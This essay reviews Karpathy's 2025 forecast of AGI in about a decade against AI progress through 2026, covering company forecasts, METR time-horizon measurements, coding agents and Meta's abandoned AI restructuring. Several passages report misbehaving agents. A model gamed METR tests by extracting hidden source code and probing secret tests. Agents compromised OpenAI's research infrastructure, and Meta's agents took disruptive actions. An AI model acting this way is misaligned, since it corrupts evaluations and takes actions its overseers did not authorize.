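Disappointing products may explain some of this softening, but not all of it. Newport (2026), in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, set Altman's January forecast beside Kevin Weil's promises about paperwork and hotel rooms and assumed that the forecast had failed. For office work this seems right. In July 2025 the model behind Operator completed less than a third of OSWorld's short tasks. Altman's admission that OpenAI had no agent to handle its own coordination is even better evidence, because the company had every reason to use one. But Altman had already written "eventually" in February, about two weeks after Operator came out and long before ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

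Karpathy suggested to Patel that much of the over-prediction was simply fundraising. AI companies did have that incentive. OpenAI announced its research goals in the same broadcast as a corporate restructuring, which it has said makes it easier to raise the vast sums it needs for computing. Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Zuckerberg also had to justify Meta's spending to investors. Meta forecast capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, spent $72 billion, and then said it might spend as much as $135 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

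Fundraising is a plausible reason for making bold claims but a poor one for toning them down, since the companies needed more money at the end of the year than at the beginning. A dated goal with a warning attached may sound more credible to investors than a slogan, but an explanation that fits both boasting and caution doesn't explain much. A motive to raise money also doesn't show whether a forecast is accurate. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results and found that company leaders were more accurate than most people with less of a financial stake.

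The best-supported explanation, at least for OpenAI, is that attention moved from office agents to coding and research. In January Weil was promoting an agent that could book a restaurant, and in October Altman was promising a research intern. Spending was also moving toward coding. Nadella told Patel that the market for coding agents had grown in about a year from under $500 million annually to several billion, and Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion or $10 billion during 2025. OpenAI didn't abandon office work, and by September 2026 it was promoting Astra for online forms and tax returns. Zuckerberg and Amodei had little need to change their focus, because they had been talking about code since the start of the year.

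### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first of its October 2025 goals, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that were part of the original goal.

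OpenAI's most quoted figure is that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in its research organization. This measures how long the agents ran, whether or not they found anything. With an eight-hour workday, it comes to about 25 hours of running time for each day a person works, or roughly one agent running around the clock per working researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) rightly pointed out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

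The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers had far more computing to run them on. The drop in requests for help sounds less impressive but is more convincing. Researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and several teams that held sessions to troubleshoot experiments noticed attendance falling. One of these teams ended its sessions to work on other improvements. The researchers who stopped asking for help had apparently found that an agent could solve the problem.

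OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so agents can still meet it with these interventions. The length of the tasks is a bigger problem, because four to eight hours is at most one working day, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for tasks of a few days.

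Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. Fortune (2026) also qualified the claim, writing that the company had succeeded "according to its own metrics". That is a good reason to want an outside test, but the claim is quite believable. In TasteVal, a competitor's model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human specialists, although the problems were fixed and easy to check. OpenAI probably met its own definition on time, though its evidence was strong for tasks of up to a day and weak for longer ones.

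Karpathy had used the word "intern" eleven days before Altman did, but he meant someone who would remember on Friday what a manager had said on Monday. OpenAI did not build that kind of intern. Its definition covers separate, well-defined tasks. OpenAI's researchers still decided what to work on and which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. When Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra some of Epoch's own research work that autumn, the model mistook a fault in its experiment for an important finding. A human intern could easily do that once, but the supervisor would then explain the mistake and expect not to see it again.

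### After coding agents improved

Once coding agents had become much better, Amodei told Patel that his old forecast, AI writing 90 percent of code, was "a very weak criterion." He listed harder ones: AI writing all the code, then doing 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then doing all of today's tasks, and eventually reducing the demand for engineers by 90 percent. He expected AI to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years. He treated ten years, which Karpathy had offered as a rough guess, as close to an upper limit, and was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by then. Most of his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

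The dramatic change that Zuckerberg had promised for 2026 went less well inside Meta. In January 2026 he said that the company's first new models would be "good", but that they mattered more for showing how fast it was improving. By August Meta had abandoned a plan to reorganize around AI and cut some teams by 60 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report describing agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". By then Meta clearly had agents that could act, but it had trouble replacing people with them.

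Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman had gone back to talking about superintelligence, which he expected to be "hugely positive". A month later he told the podcaster David Senra that he avoided using Codex for his own work. When asked what would change that, he said, "I don't really know". One executive's habits are weak evidence about a product, particularly one made for programmers. Still, his own working day had apparently not changed much in the 19 months since he forecast that agents would join the workforce.

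In its September announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself with little human help. This concern was absent from the sales talk of January 2025. The company had shut down part of its training system in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

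## Whether a decade was a pessimistic forecast

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that the world might have superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days is a little over eight years, and both John Coogan, who hosts the technology podcast TBPN, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, read the phrase as about a decade. Altman was saying that superintelligence was close, but when Karpathy gave a similar figure for AGI thirteen months later, many people took it as terrible news for the industry.

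### The reaction to the interview

According to Roytburg, Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market aggregator, wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Coogan said people in technology had "whiplash" after hearing Sutton and Karpathy within a few weeks of each other, and joked that it was time to sell AI stocks and go back to sticks and stones. Investors seemed much less worried, and one commenter noticed that Nvidia's share price had barely moved.

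Coogan thought the interview made longtime skeptics of rapid progress look good, though nothing about the technology had changed that week. Mowshowitz objected that forecasters look good when events match their predictions, not when someone else makes a similar forecast.

Karpathy had said both that the output of current agents was "slop" and that AGI was about ten years away, a combination people weren't used to hearing. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wanted more people to accept both claims. He thought that much of the marketing was nonsense, but that AI could still transform the world in 5 to 20 years and governments should act now. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position, since ten years might not be enough time to prepare.

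Karpathy responded to the reaction in a post on X on 18 October. He wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" and sounded gloomy only next to the hype. He called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" compared with a San Francisco AI house party or his readers' Twitter feeds, but still quite optimistic compared with a growing number of AI deniers and skeptics. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to a well-known scenario of very fast progress. In its *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz praised Karpathy's view as a middle position, though he thought his own was closer to that of the people at the house party.

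### Who expected AGI in one or two years?

"Do the math," Mowshowitz wrote. Dividing ten years by five or ten gives two years or one, so the people at these parties would have had to expect AGI between October 2026 and October 2027.

A few prominent people had forecast much less than a decade. Elon Musk had predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026, and Dario Amodei had said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examined a similar prediction from Amodei's company in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and expected events to clearly disprove it by mid-2027. But he expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

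Most published forecasts were longer. The best-known short one was in *AI 2027*, the scenario that FutureSearch had worked on, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, also forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question about AGI. The survey result in the table comes from the discussion of Benjamin Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030*.

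A probability of 50 percent means that the date is the forecaster's median, with even odds of the event happening before or after it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo | End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 50% |
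| Lifland | End of 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | 50% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | AI can do all tasks better than a person | 2032 | 25% |
| Metaculus | January 2026 | "Strong" AGI | November 2033 | 50% |
| Lifland | November 2025 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2035 | 50% |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI can do any economically valuable task | About 2035 | None given |
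| Ege Erdil | Spring 2025 | AI can do all remote work | 2035 | 30% |
| Ege Erdil | Spring 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 | 50% |

Karpathy's ten years was only about a quarter longer than the Metaculus forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI that August was 2029, so Karpathy's forecast was two and a half to three times as long. Mowshowitz put the people he followed at 4 to 10 years, which places Karpathy at the long end of their range. A month after the interview, Lifland's median for AGI was also 2035, though he had helped write one of the most aggressive published scenarios. The factor of five to ten therefore compares Karpathy's forecast with those of the most excited people he met, not with informed opinion in the field.

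Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI who had also appeared on Patel's podcast, in an episode titled "AGI is still 30 years away", had a much longer forecast. He estimated that the remote work AI might replace is worth about $20 trillion a year in wages. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. He expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he forecast about 20 years. By that estimate, Karpathy's forecast was rather optimistic.

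### A median, a minimum or a round number

Karpathy gave no probabilities, so readers had to decide for themselves what kind of number ten years was.

If it was a median, he thought there was a fair chance of AGI much sooner. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year until it does. With a median of ten years, the chance of it arriving within t years is

1 − 0.5^(t/10)

That gives 13 percent within two years, 29 percent within five and 75 percent within twenty. Someone with this forecast would disagree with the house-party view but still give it about a one in eight chance of being right. Lifland's forecast in June 2025 was similar, with a median of about 2032 and a 15 to 20 percent chance of AGI by 2027.

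If ten years was a minimum, as in the Fortune article's "at least a decade away", the forecast was far more pessimistic. Karpathy would then have been ruling out AGI before 2035, while the researchers in the survey gave a 25 percent chance of something at least as demanding by 2032. Even Erdil thought there was a 30 percent chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years.

Karpathy probably meant "a decade" as a round number, because he said that ten years was what it felt like. He could easily have meant seven years or fifteen. Seven years from the interview is 2032, earlier than the Metaculus date, while fifteen years is 2040, later than every median in the table except Erdil's. His answer is therefore too rough to show whether he was more or less optimistic than other forecasters.

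Newspapers made a related mistake about the *AI 2027* group's forecast. The scenario showed the group's modal forecast, the single most likely date, which tends to come before the median because there is no limit to how late AGI could arrive. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal date with a new median, which made the forecast seem to have moved back further than it had. Comparing Karpathy's ten years with the year in the scenario's title exaggerates his disagreement with the group in the same way.

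### How opinion moved afterwards

Karpathy's interview came when many forecasts were already getting longer. At the start of 2025 the Metaculus median was July 2031, and over the following year it moved more than two years later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributed this largely to disappointment with reasoning models. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve performance on messier work, such as booking a flight, but it mostly hadn't. More than two thirds of the models' gains seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which costs money with every use. Wiblin noted that some agents cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

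Wiblin also thinks 2028 to 2032 might be a decisive period. AI companies have been growing quickly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other industries, and by 2032 there may be little left to take. If AGI has not arrived by then, he expects progress to slow. This makes 2035 an awkward central estimate, because it falls just after the years when he expects the fastest progress.

Wiblin recorded this review on 29 January 2026, and it was out of date within weeks. In a February update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, he wrote that timelines were "suddenly very short again" because coding agents had become so much more useful. He warned that opinion had probably swung too far in October and was probably now swinging too far the other way. He suspected that the models had become good enough to be worth using at work, which can feel like faster progress even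 if the technology is improving at the same rate.

By July, Wiblin had more evidence, which he reviewed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. He also took back much of his argument about cost, because a new analysis found that AI cost only about 3 percent as much as a person on the tasks it completed in METR's tests. But AI was still bad at messy jobs such as running a shop. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about one year. He thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2028 but could still take until the mid-2030s.

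A one-year shift is small compared with the change in mood. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* moved a little further. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and their medians for AGI came forward by about a year and a half. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario. But its third author, Brendan Halstead, still saw a 20 percent chance that no automated coder would exist by January 2035, even if only technical difficulty held it back. AGI as Karpathy defined it is a higher standard, so a ten-year wait remained quite possible even to people who expected a much shorter one.

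### Todd's comparison of forecasts and results

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Todd found that a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

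| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | AI solves an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | METR's 80 percent time horizon reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
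| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics, where the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In July 2026, three months before OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, Wiblin was still a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics.

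"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at forecasts for 2025 made a year ahead by people who followed AI closely, a group Wiblin describes as relatively optimistic about AI. Most of their median forecasts were close. They expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, for example, and the best result was 40.7 percent. But their forecast was well below the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and they expected AI companies' annualized revenue to be $16 billion when it was about $30 billion.

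Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. Karpathy's forecast is more like a forecast of these effects than of test scores, because it was about when companies would hire agents for real jobs. Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests, but a weaker reason to doubt that models will take a long time to replace employees.

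### Bearish or aggressive?

The forecast was pessimistic compared with opinion in the industry, though less so than Karpathy's joke implied. Musk and Amodei expected AGI within about two years. If Todd's rule for company leaders also holds over longer periods, which nobody has tested, a promise of one to two years means a wait of one to six, which is still shorter than ten. Among people who published careful forecasts, Karpathy was somewhere in the slower half. His figure falls well within Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person.

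Ten years was optimistic compared with surveys of AI researchers. They expected AI to take far longer to automate all jobs than to do all tasks better than people, which is hard to make sense of. Even for doing all tasks better than people, they gave only a 25 percent chance by 2032. Those surveys have a poor record, so it was probably sensible to be more optimistic than they were.

The forecast looks even more aggressive when compared with the history of technology. Karpathy considered self-driving, his favorite example, unfinished almost forty years after Carnegie Mellon's truck, yet he expected a machine that could do any economically valuable task, at least on a computer, to take about ten more years. That is an extraordinary prediction, even for someone who thinks much of the work was already done in building language models. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who pointed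 out that skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think human-level AI was decades away or might never arrive, and now also say about ten years.

Karpathy was much more conservative about what AGI would do to the economy. He told Patel that he expected it to blend into the roughly 2 percent annual growth of recent times, as computers and mobile phones had. Patel objected that past growth had come without any increase in how well people could think, and that AGI would in effect add a huge number of new workers. Karpathy accepted the point but kept his intuition that growth would stay at about 2 percent. Mowshowitz thought this was Karpathy's real mistake, because he found it hard to see how the economy could grow as before once a machine could do nearly all work on a computer. The lack of any large effect on GDP by late 2026 doesn't settle the argument, since nobody had yet built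 a system that met Karpathy's definition of AGI.

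## What agents could do by December 2026

On 26 December 2025, ten weeks after his interview with Patel appeared, Karpathy wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to ifeng's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he compared the upheaval in software development to a magnitude 9 earthquake and the new tools to an alien machine with no manual. He thought a programmer who mastered them might become ten times as productive.

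### Karpathy's reversal

In January, Karpathy said he had written about 80 percent of his code by hand in November and left 20 percent to agents, and that in December the shares were reversed. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Agents helped him mainly by letting him take on projects that had not been worth the effort before and work on code he didn't know enough to write himself, more than by speeding up his work.

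He also listed many faults. The agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification or object when they should have. They wrote bloated code, sometimes 1,000 lines for a job that needed 100, and shortened it as soon as he complained. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". Some of these faults resemble his complaints about nanochat in October, but he no longer saw them as a reason to do most of the work himself.

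In February Karpathy gave the example of a dashboard he wanted for analyzing video from his home cameras. He described it to an agent in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved several problems on its own and delivered the finished dashboard, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He said the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He was discussing this project when he made the remark, quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents basically didn't work before December. Bugs matter less in a home dashboard than in a commercial product, where they can lose customers money.

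The Decoder links the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model it calls "Codex 5.2". Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, after METR (2025) evaluated it.

A fairly ordinary improvement in the models could have produced this sudden change in habits. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the job by hand after all. With a success rate of p, using the agent takes on average

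20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

which is less than 60 only if p is above one third. At a success rate of 30 percent, the agent costs the programmer two minutes per job. At 50 percent it saves ten. A programmer who notices the difference will start handing over nearly every job of that kind, though the agent still fails half the time.

By March Karpathy had more or less stopped writing code by hand. He told the podcast No Priors that he worried about leaving his token allowance unused, and called his condition "AI psychosis". He still criticized agents in a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia, which Dubach summarizes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganize a 100,000-line program, yet it advised him to walk to a car wash, where he would need his car. An agent working on MenuGen, his restaurant menu app, had matched customers' payments to their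 accounts by email address, so anyone who paid with a different address would have lost the purchase. He said reading the agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack".

He also proposed testing agents in that interview by telling one to build and deploy MenuGen without his ever opening a settings page. Those pages had taken up most of a week in 2025, and he spoke of avoiding them as still in the future.

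In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which gave him a professional stake in the success of agents. He didn't have that stake when he called them slop, or when he changed his mind.

He does not appear to have withdrawn or repeated the ten-year estimate. His posts of early 2026 were about coding, not agents that an employer would hire. In the Sequoia interview he said that everything could eventually be automated, starting with work whose results can be checked, but Dubach mentions no date.

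### METR's time horizons after the interview

When Karpathy spoke to Patel, GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had published. The figures below show the longest tasks each model could complete at the two success rates, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
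| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | — |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Both the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures use METR's older set of tasks, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Opus 4.5 doubled the 50 percent horizon but barely changed the 80 percent one, yet it was one of the models that won Karpathy over. This makes sense for someone who reads the agent's work before using it, but a shop that lets an agent issue refunds unchecked would have noticed little improvement.

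METR's time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then in March corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

Much of the trouble is that METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR says its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old set. None took longer than 30 hours. To find a 50 percent horizon, researchers need tasks that the model fails, and the best models were completing nearly everything. The estimate then depends on a handful of long tasks. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

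Cheating caused another problem in June, when METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to get around the rules. The model made such attempts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. Counting these runs as failures may underrate what the model could have done honestly, but counting them as successes gives credit for work nobody would want.

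METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the ratio between Astra's two horizons is the same as for models from late 2025 and early 2026, its 80 percent horizon would be between four and nine hours.

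Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Measuring them would be very expensive. If METR had three people attempt each of 20 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 2,400 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail.

Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

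In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have been easier to achieve for this reason. This doesn't apply to the 50 percent horizons since Karpathy's interview, which are all well above 30 minutes.

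Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result was near the top of her January range.

### From a week-long task to a job

The six-month job at the online shop is about 1,000 working hours, which is 25 times Astra's horizon, or between four and five doublings. If this trend held, with a doubling every 3.6 months, then by early 2028 a model would have even odds of completing a 1,000-hour task.

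But a six-month job is not one 1,000-hour task. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour work, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. In its long tasks, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on earlier ones. Much of the shop's work is more like the thousand short problems, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent remembers the accountant's rule from one problem to the next.

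METR also bases its task times on how long a newcomer would take, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who has worked on a program for years could finish some "two-hour" tasks in much less time. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to agents. Faisal reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam estimated that the same models would have horizons 41 and 33 times as long on METR's tasks, or roughly six and nine hours.

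The nine-hour and 16-minute figures measure different things. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks. Employees may also ask agents to do impossible tasks, an objection he discusses, and familiar work takes them less time than it would take a newcomer. If familiarity made OpenAI's staff five times as fast, the nine hours would shrink to less than two, which is still nearly seven times 16 minutes. OpenAI says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the difference is clear, even if a factor of 33 is probably too high.

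### Agents with jobs

METR has also studied whether agents speed up real work. Its early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that newer models made developers noticeably faster, but it no longer trusted the method. The trial required developers to do some randomly chosen tasks without AI. Some refused to take part, or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Their reluctance to give up their agents, even for one task, is also evidence that agents had become very useful. Other developers ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

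Meta tried a much more ambitious plan, Project OT (short for Organization Transformation), which Mark Zuckerberg and his deputies drew up at a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026. Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. AI would do much of the routine work of thousands of employees. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become pods of three to five people who supervised agents, and engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* adds that executives had seen startups organized this way, some of them in Asia.

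The plan included layoffs in May and November. In the May round, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Zuckerberg dropped the November round hours before the May layoffs began, Arise News reports.

Those 8,000 jobs shouldn't be counted as work that agents took over. Zuckerberg abandoned the larger plan partly because the AI had produced disappointing results, and agents had at times taken the "large-scale, disruptive actions" that Ars Technica described in August. Meta had also been recording employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach agents to use a computer as people do, which suggests that agents couldn't yet do so well enough to take over the work. It paused the recording in June.

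TechSpot attributes the retreat to employee resistance as well as technical problems, though nobody outside Meta can say how much each contributed. In Meta's internal survey, the share of employees who viewed the company favorably fell from 74 to 55 percent. If its workers had welcomed the change, the company might have kept using the same agents for longer.

AI-run shops are a smaller test but closer to Karpathy's, because the agent is responsible for the whole job. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them and lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire such an agent. Newer models did better in a second trial that year, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

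There are some signs of an effect on hiring. A Stanford study found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 19 percent relative to less exposed occupations, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Even if no agent could hold a beginner's job, employers may be hiring fewer beginners because experienced staff with AI tools get more done. Employers may also be anticipating agents that don't exist yet, as Meta did.

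### Weak models or slow employers?

Arvind Narayanan argues that a technology can be good enough for years before it changes the economy. In his July 2026 keynote, he compared AI with electricity, which people had to find uses for and adopt after discovering its principles. He concluded that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the absence of agents from most offices is poor evidence about what agents can do.

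Adoption is uneven. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, according to a Microsoft report that ifeng cites, but the share was 64.3 percent in Singapore and 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Far fewer people paid for it. The investment firm a16z found that 4.5 percent of the US consumers whose electronic receipts it sampled subscribed to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1 percent a year earlier. These figures don't measure use at work specifically, and they include people who only ask for help with an email.

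OpenAI reported in August that the companies using AI most heavily generated 8.3 times as many tokens per employee as ordinary companies did. Both groups could buy the same models, so the difference must come from the companies, though some may have more work that suits AI.

In October 2026, Karpathy roughly estimated that 20 million of the world's 8 billion people were using the best models for complicated projects, and that perhaps 5,000 had access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. He described those systems as thousands of agents working together for weeks on enormous software projects. He thought most people ask for such small things that they can't notice how much better the models have become. Karpathy works at Anthropic and may well be among the 5,000, so outsiders have no good way to check his claims.

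Organizations with strong reasons to use agents and few obstacles can help separate the two explanations. OpenAI and Google don't need to persuade their lawyers to buy their own models, and their engineers know how to use them. The 80 percent horizons of 9 and 16 minutes suggest that agents there are not yet doing long jobs with little help, as they would be if slow adoption were the whole explanation. Epoch AI had similar reasons to use agents for its own work, but Hong found that even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index fell short of its standard for employees.

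The models' limitations are the main obstacle to an agent that can do a whole job, but for narrower work the obstacle is often slow adoption by employers. By December 2026 the best agents could handle most short office tasks in a browser, and OpenAI was selling Astra for updating customer records and organizing calendars. Yet ordinary companies were using AI far less than the heaviest users, so use of agents would probably keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving.

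### Scoring the forecast

By December 2026, 14 months of Karpathy's ten years had passed. His claims differ in how much of the answer can already be known.

| Reading of "a decade" | Record by December 2026 | When the answer will be known |
|---|---|---|
| People will work with agents that keep improving for ten years | Correct so far | 2035, or earlier if progress stops |
| Employee-like agents will take about ten years | None yet, though coding agents improved much faster than he expected | Soon, if such an agent arrives early; otherwise not before 2035 |
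| AGI will take about ten years | No AGI by his definition | After 2035, unless it arrives much earlier |
| AGI will take at least ten years | Not yet contradicted | Any day, if it is wrong; October 2035, if it is right |

Nobody can confirm any of these before 2035. Events could refute the last one sooner, but that is the version Karpathy probably didn't intend.

The lack of an employee-like agent so far counts slightly in his favor. Suppose one forecaster's median estimate for the arrival of such an agent is ten years and another's is two, and each assumes that the chance of arrival stays the same every month. The first would have given a 92 percent chance that none would exist after 14 months, and the second 67 percent. The lack of one was therefore about 1.4 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second, which should barely change the view of someone who started out undecided.

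The speed of the change in coding is evidence against the decade estimate. Karpathy's hiring test was whether Patel would rather give work to Claude or Codex than to his staff, and within ten weeks Karpathy preferred to give agents most of his own programming. He still chose the projects, caught wrong assumptions and read the code. A manager does roughly the same for a new intern, but expects the intern to need less supervision by the end of the summer.
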